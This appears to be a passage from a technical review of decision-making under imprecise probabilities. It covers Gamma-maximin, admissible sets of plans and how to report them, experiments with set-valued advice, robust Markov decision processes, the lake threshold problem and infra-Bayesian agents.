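Research meets a threshold of £50 per patient under every distribution and a threshold of £800 under none. At £250, it meets the threshold under the reference distribution but not under some others, and Gamma-maximin rejects it. Better evidence could also change the choice of treatment, because each of the two strategies is best under some of the distributions. An actual trial would remove only part of the uncertainty. Under the reference distribution, a trial with 150 patients in each group is worth about £243 per patient.

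The Gamma-maximin value of information can also exceed its value under every single distribution. Suppose one action yields 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, another yields the reverse, and nothing is known about which state is true. Without information, either action could lose 1. Perfect information guarantees a gain of 1, an improvement of 2, although its value under any single distribution is at most 1. If the planner can toss a fair coin to choose between the actions, the expected value without information is 0 in both states, so the improvement falls to 1.

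Free information never has negative value under Gamma-maximin if the planner compares whole plans in advance and may ignore the result. Iskandar gives an example in which a planner who cannot ignore the result does worse. One action always yields 0. Another yields 1 if a signal agrees with a hidden state and −1 if it does not, and the evidence does not show whether they always agree or always disagree. A planner who must choose different actions for different signals has a worst-case expected payoff of −0.5, while one who can ignore the signal takes the safe action and gets 0.

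An automatic trigger removes the planner's freedom to ignore a signal. Before installing one, a planner should treat the signal and the response as a single plan and compare it with doing nothing. If the response could make matters worse under some of the distributions, the trigger can start a review instead.

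## What to report to people who approve or use the set

The planner should write a report at the time of commitment that states the commitment and the reasons for it. Approvers need the report to judge the assumptions, and operators need it to see which choices are still open. If a trigger later starts a review, the reviewers may not be the people who approved the plan or are carrying it out, so they need the report to work out what has changed since it was written.

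### What readers would get wrong without it

These uses call for six items. The full list is inferred from how people use admissible sets, but several items already appear in published work.

| Item | Wrong inference if it is missing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The uncertainty assumed, and the evidence for it | The plans are acceptable whatever happens | Published practice |
| The rule and the slack | Every plan outside the set is bad | Published practice |
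| Whether the list is complete or a sample | A plan missing from the list failed the test | Published for some methods, such as ORACLE |
| Each plan's robustness, with the measure named | All the plans are equally safe | Single measures are published practice; giving several is an inference |
| The chosen plan and the reason for choosing it | It is better than every other plan in the set | Inference |
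| The conditions that would end the commitment | The approval has no time limit | Published practice for adaptive pathways |

In the five-action example, a reader told only that $a_5$ failed could think it a poor action, even though it would have passed under interval dominance.

The third item should also cover options the planner excluded before the search. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) let residents of an Arctic town design its energy supply. The researchers had excluded coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because even small reactors would be too big for the town. Some residents asked for both. Without an explanation, they could have assumed that both had been excluded for cost.

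The report should give the formula for a measure along with the score, because the measure's name can hide a judgement. For example, the same researchers gave each energy system a score for "vulnerability". Half of the score comes from dependence on imports, a fifth from dependence on the weather, a fifth from a lack of stored heat, and a tenth from the system's complexity. The researchers chose these weights themselves, and other weights could change how the systems rank.

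If people will choose from the set repeatedly, the report also needs an assumption about how they will choose, which Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues call a choice function. Suppose a set contains two treatments with success rates of 0.8 and 0.6. Its worst-case value is 0.6, and its average value is 0.7 if doctors pick at random. If doctors have picked the better treatment nine times out of ten and continue to do so, the average is 0.78. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues recommend calculating both averages. The 0.7 is a safe minimum as long as doctors choose better than chance, while the 0.78 depends on them continuing to choose as they have in the past.

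### A specimen report

The walker in the Lake District can buy the newspaper for 0.5. The figures below follow from Huntley and Troffaes' model with a contamination of 0.1, and the layout is an inference.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy the newspaper at 0.5, and whether to take the waterproof |
| Uncertainty | The newspaper predicts rain with probability 0.6. The chance of rain is 0.7 after that forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. A tenth of the probability could fall anywhere. That share is a judgement, equivalent to 18 days of records under the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$. |
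| Rule and slack | Maximality, applied to whole plans, with no slack. E-admissibility gives the same result. |
| Completeness | The planner compared all six plans. One is admissible. |
| Chosen plan | Buy the newspaper and take the waterproof only if it predicts rain |
| Reason | This plan has a higher expected utility than each rival under every distribution considered. Its smallest lead is 0.08. |
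| Robustness | Lower expectation 12.33. Maximum regret 0. It stays the only admissible plan up to a contamination of 0.113. |
| Review before buying if | The price is above 0.58, the walker has reason to doubt more than 0.113 of the probability, or the shop has no newspapers |
| If there are no newspapers | The evidence does not rank the two remaining plans. Take the waterproof, because its lower expectation is 12.25, against 11.75 for leaving it. |

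Most of this would be unnecessary for a real walk, but the robustness entry shows why a recommendation alone is not enough. The plan can tolerate contamination of up to 0.113 and the planner assumed 0.1, so there is little room for error. Someone who read only "buy the newspaper and follow it" would not know this.

The walker could also follow a dry forecast and get wet. Under the reference model, this has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so one such day is not evidence that the plan was wrong. An approver who knows this beforehand is less likely to blame the planner for bad luck.

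### Events that require a new report

If a planner reports every new observation, most people will soon stop reading the reports. Four kinds of event justify a new report, though this list is also an inference.

The chosen plan may leave the set. If the newspaper's price rises above 1.58, buying it is no longer admissible, and the walker needs a different plan.

The set may become empty. This cannot happen with maximality or E-admissibility when the list of plans is finite and the credal set is closed, but it can when plans must stay within a fixed limit. On the island that chose between wind and solar, no plan was within 4 per cent of the lowest cost under both sets of prices. When the set is empty, whoever approved the limit should decide whether to accept a higher cost or look for new options, and an operator should not raise the limit without asking them.

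The planner may revise the credal set. If the walker comes to trust the newspaper less and raises the contamination from 0.1 to 0.12, following the forecast is still admissible, but both plans without a newspaper become admissible too. The walker can keep the same plan, but the reason given in the specimen is no longer true. Anyone who approved the plan because it was better than every rival should hear about the change.

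If an irreversible step would remove alternatives, the report has to come before the step, while people can still object. For example, buying the newspaper removes the two plans that don't include it. It also makes following the forecast more robust, because the walker has spent the 0.5 whether or not they follow it. Following the forecast then remains the only admissible choice up to a contamination of 6/31, or about 0.194.

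### Experiments with people choosing actions

A clear report is of little use if people choose badly from the set. Milani Fard and Pineau used a web game to test how well people choose. Players had ten clicks to visit as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as possible. After each click, the system searched for the word the player had clicked and opened one of the top eight results at random. Some players had no help, while for others the computer highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a slack of 10 per cent, based on 200,000 simulated moves. The table shows the average number of pages found, with the number of players in brackets.

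| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | p-value for the hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 (86) | 2.63 (86) | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 (67) | 5.61 (97) | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 (98) | 4.39 (83) | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 (92) | 3.42 (123) | 0.46 |

For the first three words, people with hints found 15 to 36 per cent more pages than people without them, and did better than the computer. For "animal", the hints made no clear difference. The computer was much worse than people at finding that word, so its hints were less useful.

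The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Milani Fard and Pineau used seven target words but could not collect enough data for three of them. With a standard correction for four comparisons, only a p-value below 0.0125 counts as significant, and only "marriage" meets it. No group saw hints from the single best action, so the benefit may have come from having hints at all rather than from having a set.

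A larger experiment partly separates these effects. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only those whose scores were close enough to the best. The researchers varied this margin from so narrow that players had almost no choice to so wide that they could take any action.

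Players with the sets did about 30 per cent better than players without them, and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent alone. The agent was far better than unaided players, so blocking bad moves could account for much of the 30 per cent gain. The 2 per cent gain is a better estimate of what human choice added, because following the agent is the same as choosing from a set of one action. These sets also have no worst-case guarantee, because the margin applies only to the agent's scores.

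Both experiments suggest that a set helps when the model is good enough to exclude poor actions and people can still improve on its first choice. A report to users should therefore include how well the model and unaided people have each done on similar decisions. This is an inference from two games, neither of which involved doctors or engineers doing their own work.

### Experiments with prediction sets

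Conformal prediction sets offer a person several possible answers to one question, such as what a picture shows. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a pre-registered experiment in which participants chose one label from all those possible. The experiment compared two types of set that contained the right answer equally often, to separate the effect of how a set expresses uncertainty from the effect of how often it is right. As the title indicates, the conclusion favours conformal sets. The researchers also measured how long people took, because a set could speed them up by narrowing the options or slow them down by giving them more to think about.

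*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) is more cautious. It points out that a conformal set does not determine how a person should use it, and that it is still unclear how such sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. For example, a set of three possible diagnoses does not show whether they are equally likely or how large the loss from a wrong choice would be. A planner who reports a set of actions should therefore include each action's value or regret, so that users do not treat all the options as equal.

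### Stakeholders and energy plans

Vågerö and colleagues worked in Longyearbyen, a town on Svalbard whose energy system has no connection to the mainland. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5 per cent of the population, each spent roughly 5 to 20 minutes with an interactive tool. Five sliders controlled investment in wind, solar, heat storage and hydrogen, and spending on imported green fuels. The tool drew on 56,050 precomputed energy systems and allowed only feasible combinations costing up to 125 per cent more than the lowest-cost system. Residents could see how moving the sliders affected measures such as emissions, prices and land use.

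Residents who gave priority to a measure generally chose systems that did better on it than the systems others chose, except when the measure was the price of heat. But the median resident chose a system costing 91 per cent more than the cheapest one, and when the researchers asked how much extra would be acceptable, the median answer was 15 per cent. Almost half of the residents had named the price of electricity as a priority.

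Some residents may not have expected to pay, since the Norwegian government heavily subsidises the town. Others may not have understood what the percentage meant for them, and the sliders' starting positions may have influenced their choices. Vågerö and colleagues suggest showing the extra cost as a household bill. As far as they know, nobody read the information sheet they provided, but residents often put questions to the researcher who was there. The most important assumptions should therefore appear beside the choices rather than in a separate document.

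The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that residents chose better with the tool than they would have with a few fixed scenarios. Vågerö and colleagues cite earlier research in which interactive tools did not necessarily improve understanding more than a few selected scenarios did.

A long list of plans can be even harder to use. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) produced 691 energy plans for Ruhr University Bochum, costing up to 30 per cent more than the cheapest. Almost every technology could vary across its full feasible range, which made it hard to reach a decision from the list alone. They also report that people in an earlier study by Esser and colleagues found a large set of plans difficult to interpret.

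The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including students, staff, energy managers and utility providers, to find out what they cared about, and turned their answers into 11 measures. In a second round, 11 stakeholders set weights for the measures, and a computer ranked all the plans for each stakeholder. The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder, and no plan was in everyone's top 10 per cent. But every plan in any stakeholder's top 10 per cent used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre at full capacity. For four other technologies, the range in these top groups was at least 65 per cent narrower than in the full list.

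So the raw set did not settle the decision, but the rankings showed where people agreed. The stakeholders gave their weights in interviews and did not choose among the plans, so the study does not show that they would accept the plans at the top of their rankings. One stakeholder declined to give any weights for the environmental measures. A report that uses such rankings should identify missing weights, because a person who gives no weight is not necessarily indifferent.

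### Who should receive what, and when

The people who need a report also have information that belongs in it. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, using the case of the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies fresh water. The first policy was to keep a reserve 20 centimetres deep and let the lake's level vary more during the year. Later options included increasing the reserve to 40 to 50 centimetres, sending more river water to the lake, and accepting shortages.

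The researchers interviewed six people from national and regional water bodies, a nature organisation and a farming organisation. The interviewees could easily name assumptions that might fail, but found it hard to say at what value the policy should change. One proposed trigger was that the lake's supply "frequently" fell short of the region's requirements, with no frequency given and nobody named to decide what the region required.

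Hermans and colleagues found two causes of missing triggers. Technical triggers, such as the amount of climate change that would make a measure ineffective, need expert analysis. Political triggers, such as how many shortages are acceptable, need a decision about values, and officials may avoid precise figures because they want flexibility. Experts should therefore propose the technical triggers, while political decision-makers and the public bodies responsible for the policy should set the political ones. If a planner sets a missing political trigger alone, readers could mistake the planner's preference for an agreed limit.

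The table extends this division to the rest of the report. Hermans and colleagues found the split between technical and political triggers, but most of the rest is inference.

| Who | What they should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve the plan | All six items, and the political triggers they have to set | Before commitment, and at each event that requires a new report |
| Technical experts | The model, the evidence and the calculations | Before approval, and when observations no longer fit the model |
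| People who carry out the plan | The actions still allowed, the slack left and the last date for each alternative | Before each step |
| People the plan affects | How the plans differ on what matters to them, including what they would pay | While the alternatives are still open |

The people carrying out a plan also need a way to tell the planner about departures from it, and a reason to report them. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for expensive replacement parts. Its engineers ordered the components separately to stay below the approval limit, which made the system more reliable but cost more. A manager who monitored only the official policy would not have known that the engineers had changed it in practice. Collecting data takes time, and Hermans and colleagues argue that those who do the work should get something useful in return.

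They also recommend stating the values expected along the way as well as the final trigger. Their interviewees gave only final values. For example, if a plan must change when yearly shortages reach ten, and the planner expects two by 2030, six that year would be an early warning. Without the expected figure, a reader would see only that the count was still below ten.

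## When a set is worth more than one optimal plan, and when it is not

Computing, explaining and monitoring a set of plans takes more work than doing the same for one plan. Some methods that return a single plan also allow for errors in the model, so a set should be compared with the plans from those methods as well as with the ordinary optimum.

### Three ways to return one plan

A planner with one probability distribution can maximise expected value. If the evidence supports several distributions, the planner can average them first. A planner with no probabilities can use Laplace's rule, which gives every scenario the same weight, as Robert Lempert describes in a chapter of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019). The planner can instead maximise the worst-case outcome (Wald's rule) or, given a credal set, the lowest expected value across its distributions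 (Gamma-maximin). Savage's rule minimises the maximum regret.

The table shows the results of these methods on the five-action example, with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) as the reference distribution and the original intervals as the credal set. The admissible set contains the actions that pass maximality or E-admissibility.

| | Expected value | Worst case | Maximum regret | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_2$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ |
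| Loss if the reference is right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Largest expected loss if it is wrong | 1.3 | 1.45 | 1.3 | 1.3 to 3.15 |
| Linear programs for $n$ options | none | $n$ | up to $n^2-n$ | $n$ for E-admissibility, up to $n^2-n$ for maximality |
| What people must decide | the probabilities | the width of the credal set | the credal set and the list of rivals | the credal set and the final choice |
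| Does it settle the choice? | yes, except for ties | yes, except for ties | yes, except for ties | only if one plan survives |

The losses for the set are ranges because they depend on who chooses from it, and a set does not protect anyone from a bad choice. Someone who picks $a_1$ instead of $a_2$ gains 1.3 if the true distribution is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and loses 3.15 if it is (0.1, 0.25, 0.65). If these were the only two possibilities, that person would need to be at least 71 per cent sure of the first to prefer $a_1$. The set is therefore worth having only if the person choosing knows or cares about something that the model leaves out.

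### Robust Markov decision processes

When decisions repeat, a planner can apply the worst-case rule to a robust Markov decision process. The planner specifies a set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This problem is NP-hard in general, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It becomes much easier if the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in the others. If each action's probabilities also vary independently, the best worst-case value satisfies

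$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

and the planner can find it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, proves that a related method, policy iteration, is efficient when the planner limits either the largest single error in the probabilities or the sum of the errors. For some other ways of measuring the error, Asadi proves hardness results. In two of Huynh and colleagues' four problems, computing one robust policy was also much faster than computing a set.

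Treating the probabilities as independent can lead to a poor choice. Suppose a ferry must make two crossings, and a wind that helps one hinders the other. The ferry completes the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of completing both is never below 0.24. If the planner lets the two probabilities vary independently, the worst case is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a bus that arrives with probability 0.2 looks better, even though the ferry is the better choice in every wind. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that rectangular sets, which let probabilities vary independently in this way, are in general the only ones compatible with dynamic programming. A planner who wants to keep the link between the crossings therefore needs another way to compute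 the answer.

If the probabilities for different actions in the same state are linked, the best worst-case policy may have to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this would be hard to explain to healthcare practitioners, because part of the decision would depend on a random number generator.

Policies with the same worst case can also differ greatly in other cases. In an example from Abate and colleagues, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Both are worth nothing if $\xi$ is 0, so the worst-case rule treats them as equal. If $\xi$ is 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 4.5 and the second 6.2. (A caption in the paper calls the first action better, but the equations show that the second is.) Abate and colleagues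 therefore take the policies with the best worst case and keep only those that no other policy dominates, which adds little computation. They also object that planning for the worst case means assuming an opponent, when wind, for example, does not change in response to a drone's flight plan.

### A town and its lake

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared optimal, robust and precautionary strategies for a town that wants to develop without ruining its lake. Above an unknown concentration of phosphorus, the lake turns cloudy. A course exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Potential Pitfalls of Predict-Then-Act* (2025), sets out the model and re-runs part of the study. If $X_t$ is the concentration and $L_t$ the town's emissions, the next year's concentration is

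$$X_{t+1}=0.2X_t+b_t+L_t+r_t.$$

The natural inflow $b_t$ averages 0.1. The last term is 0.25 if the concentration has reached the threshold, because the lake then recycles phosphorus, and 0 otherwise. The town gains 1 for each unit of emissions and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. The threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the town's scientists think it is probably near 0.8.

The optimal strategy for that estimate starts with emissions of 0.31. From an initial concentration of 0.125, this raises the lake's concentration to about 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435 in one year. If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake has already turned cloudy. Stopping all emissions would not clear it, because a cloudy lake without emissions settles at 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44, which is above the threshold. The exercise compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts at 0.01 and keeps a larger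 safety margin. The values below are discounted totals over 100 years.

| True threshold | Strategy for the best estimate | Cautious strategy | Regret of the worse strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

Lempert and Collins used three definitions of a robust strategy. Under one, it is the strategy with the lowest weighted average of regret under the best estimate and regret under the least favourable one. With the figures in the table, the town should follow its best estimate only if it puts the odds on that estimate above 37 to 1. Under another, a robust strategy has acceptable regret over a wide range of thresholds. The third favours strategies that keep options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

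The figures in the table are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the study could not be fully reproduced and the cautious strategy's settings had to be read off a chart. The study also used a simple simulated lake with a known cost of pollution, and it did not test whether giving the townspeople a set would lead to a better decision.

The result does not show that averaging fails, either. The scientists' estimate gives a probability well under 1 per cent to thresholds so low that the damage would be permanent. If the town instead gave a threshold of 0.3 a probability of 3 per cent and one of 0.9 the rest, maximising expected value would also favour the cautious strategy. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) makes the general case for averaging. Once people average over the possible thresholds, each extra unit of pollution adds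 a little to the chance of a collapse, so the expected damage rises gradually instead of jumping at a single point. But according to Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem*, an earlier study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock found that even people who maximise expected utility can make a lake collapse periodically when they are unsure of its threshold.

A later study, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, comes closer to testing a set. It searches for strategies that balance several objectives in different ways, tests them under other assumptions about the lake, and uses interactive charts to help people choose among them.

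### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose models may not include the true environment. The agent holds a set of evaluators, each of which gives a return $f$ the value

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+b,$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a weight and $b$ an offset. It picks the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. This resembles Gamma-maximin, but the offset changes what happens after an observation. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds what its policy would have earned there to $b$ instead of discarding it.

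For example, suppose Seidenfeld's coin lands heads, and let $p$ be the probability of the uncertain event. If the agent keeps the matching bet, it counts $0.5p$ from heads and $0.5(1-p)$ from tails, for a total of 0.5. If it switches to the sure 0.4, it counts $0.2+0.5(1-p)$, which could be as low as 0.325. It therefore keeps the bet, whereas an ordinary Gamma-maximin agent switches.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, it repeatedly chose between two arms. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, possibly to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at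 least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that was certain of an unfavourable prior chose the first and risked an average of 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour the second arm. Minimising maximum regret would favour it too, because the maximum regret is 0.3 for the second arm and 0.5 for the first. Maximality would keep both arms, so a set would leave the agent undecided even though the infra-Bayesian method, a uniform prior and minimax regret all select the second.

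A second test included a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-looking arm could also lose the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. Regret is the expected loss relative to an agent that knows the true world.

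| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution prevented most of the catastrophes, but it lost a lot of reward when the danger was rare, because in mostly safe worlds the agent took the lower-reward arm almost every time.

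The Bayesian agent that did badly was almost certain of something false. Aryal and colleagues did not test starting probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent, but their published figures allow a rough estimate of where the choice would change. Pulling the trapped arm loses an average of 9.6 per pull in a risky world, while avoiding it gives up 0.4 per pull in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that ignores what it might learn should therefore avoid the arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above about 4 per cent.

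The tests covered only problems without changing states, with few outcomes and few hypotheses. Planning over several steps, where sets are hardest to compute, has not yet been tested. The agent also did well in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor anticipates its choice, but there it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. As with the lake, the experiment compared agents that each ended up with one action, so it provides evidence about caution and overconfidence but not about the value of giving someone a set.

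### The case for one plan

A set of admissible plans postpones the choice, since someone must eventually act on one of them. The planner then has to choose by some other means, such as a second criterion, habit or a coin toss, whereas a complete ranking would have made the basis for the choice explicit. A planner who intends to choose the plan with the lowest maximum regret from the set could have started with that rule.

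An averaged distribution ranks every pair of plans, apart from exact ties. If the credal set includes averages of its members, the best plan under an averaged distribution is also E-admissible, because that distribution is in the set. An agent that sticks to one distribution avoids Elga's double refusal without having to remember its earlier choices, and it has much less to compute in a decision tree.

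The argument extends to agents in general. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences ends up following an E-admissible plan. An agent with complete preferences could follow the same plan by adopting a distribution that makes it best. If the incomplete agent needs an extra rule to avoid drifting into a worse plan, as in Petersen's proposal, the complete agent is simpler and does just as well. (Plans that pass only maximality have no such distribution, but a lottery beats them.)

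An agent can also use a set internally and still return one decision. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build a credal set for each new case, making it larger when the training data contain few similar cases. Their rule then picks one prediction, guarding against the least favourable distribution in the set. One setting controls how wide the set is, and another how much the rule concentrates on the largest losses. At one extreme the rule minimises the expected loss, and at the other it prepares for the worst outcome. Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in their experiments with little loss of average performance.

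### What the ranking depends on

The main reply is that nobody may be able to defend the weights in the average. Take the two committee members from the five-action example, with distributions (0.1, 0.25, 0.65) and (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). If the first member's weight is $w$, the three surviving actions are worth

$$5.6-2.3w,\qquad 4.3+2.15w,\qquad 5.$$

The average therefore favours $a_1$ when $w$ is below 0.26, $a_2$ when it is above 0.33, and $a_3$ in between. Planners who set $w$ at 0.25 and at 0.35 will firmly recommend different actions, though neither may have a reason for the number. Lempert, in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, suggests finding out which contested views change the ranking, then looking for actions that hold up under many of them. People can sometimes agree on such an action without agreeing on the probabilities.

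A defender of averaging can answer that the planner could report the best plan and the weights at which it would change. This removes much of the disagreement, but such a report lists every plan that is best for some weight, so it is close to an E-admissible set plus a recommendation.

The argument that a complete agent can copy an incomplete one works best in hindsight. Once the incomplete agent has followed $a_1$, we can find a distribution that makes $a_1$ best. Before the choice, different distributions support different actions, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them. The agents also differ in that, as with the walker, a tiny improvement in one option breaks a complete agent's tie but may not settle an incomplete agent's choice when the evidence leaves it open. This difference may not matter for an automatic agent with a fixed task, but it does when the incompleteness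 is meant to leave the decision to someone else, such as a patient.

The set also preserves information for that person, such as which treatments were nearly as good as the best one in the model. This helps only if someone looks at the alternatives, and even then the benefit may be small, as it was in the wildfire game.

### A working test

The planner should first check how many plans are admissible. If only one is, as in the oil wildcatter's problem, the single-plan methods choose that same plan. If several are, the choice of method depends on the evidence, whether mistakes are reversible, how much time there is, and whether anyone will use the alternatives.

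| Situation | What to return |
|---|---|
| Good evidence, and nobody will use the alternatives | The plan with the highest expected value |
| Weak evidence, reversible mistakes, and nobody will use the alternatives | The best plan under an averaged distribution, with regular reviews |
| Weak evidence, irreversible harm possible, and nobody will use the alternatives | The plan with the best worst case or the lowest maximum regret |
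| Good evidence, but the model omits things that people care about | The plans within a stated slack |
| Weak evidence, and someone with relevant knowledge has time to choose | The E-admissible or maximal plans, with a default |

The planner can use a single distribution if the best plan stays the same across the errors they think plausible, which the robustness radius can test. When mistakes are reversible, the planner can learn from them, and permanent caution may lose more than it saves, as it did in the mostly safe worlds. When mistakes are irreversible, the planner should work out how likely the harm must be for caution to be the better choice. For the two lake strategies, that threshold is about 2.6 per cent. If the evidence cannot rule out a probability that high, the planner should not rely on the best estimate alone. Worst-case planning suits a fixed requirement, such as keeping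 the lake clear, while minimising maximum regret suits a planner who also wants to limit the losses from unnecessary caution.

Before offering a set of plans to other people, the planner should remove any plan whose possible harm those people could not accept or undo. Neither maximality nor E-admissibility removes such plans automatically. In the lake example, the strategy that is optimal for the best estimate is still E-admissible if the credal set contains the scientists' distribution, but the town may reasonably refuse to consider it.

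The planner can judge whether anyone will use the alternatives by asking who will choose, what that person knows that the model leaves out, and when they must choose. A water authority with a year to consult residents can use a set of reservoir plans. A drone with half a second to avoid a tree needs one action, although its designers can compare several policies before the flight and install one.
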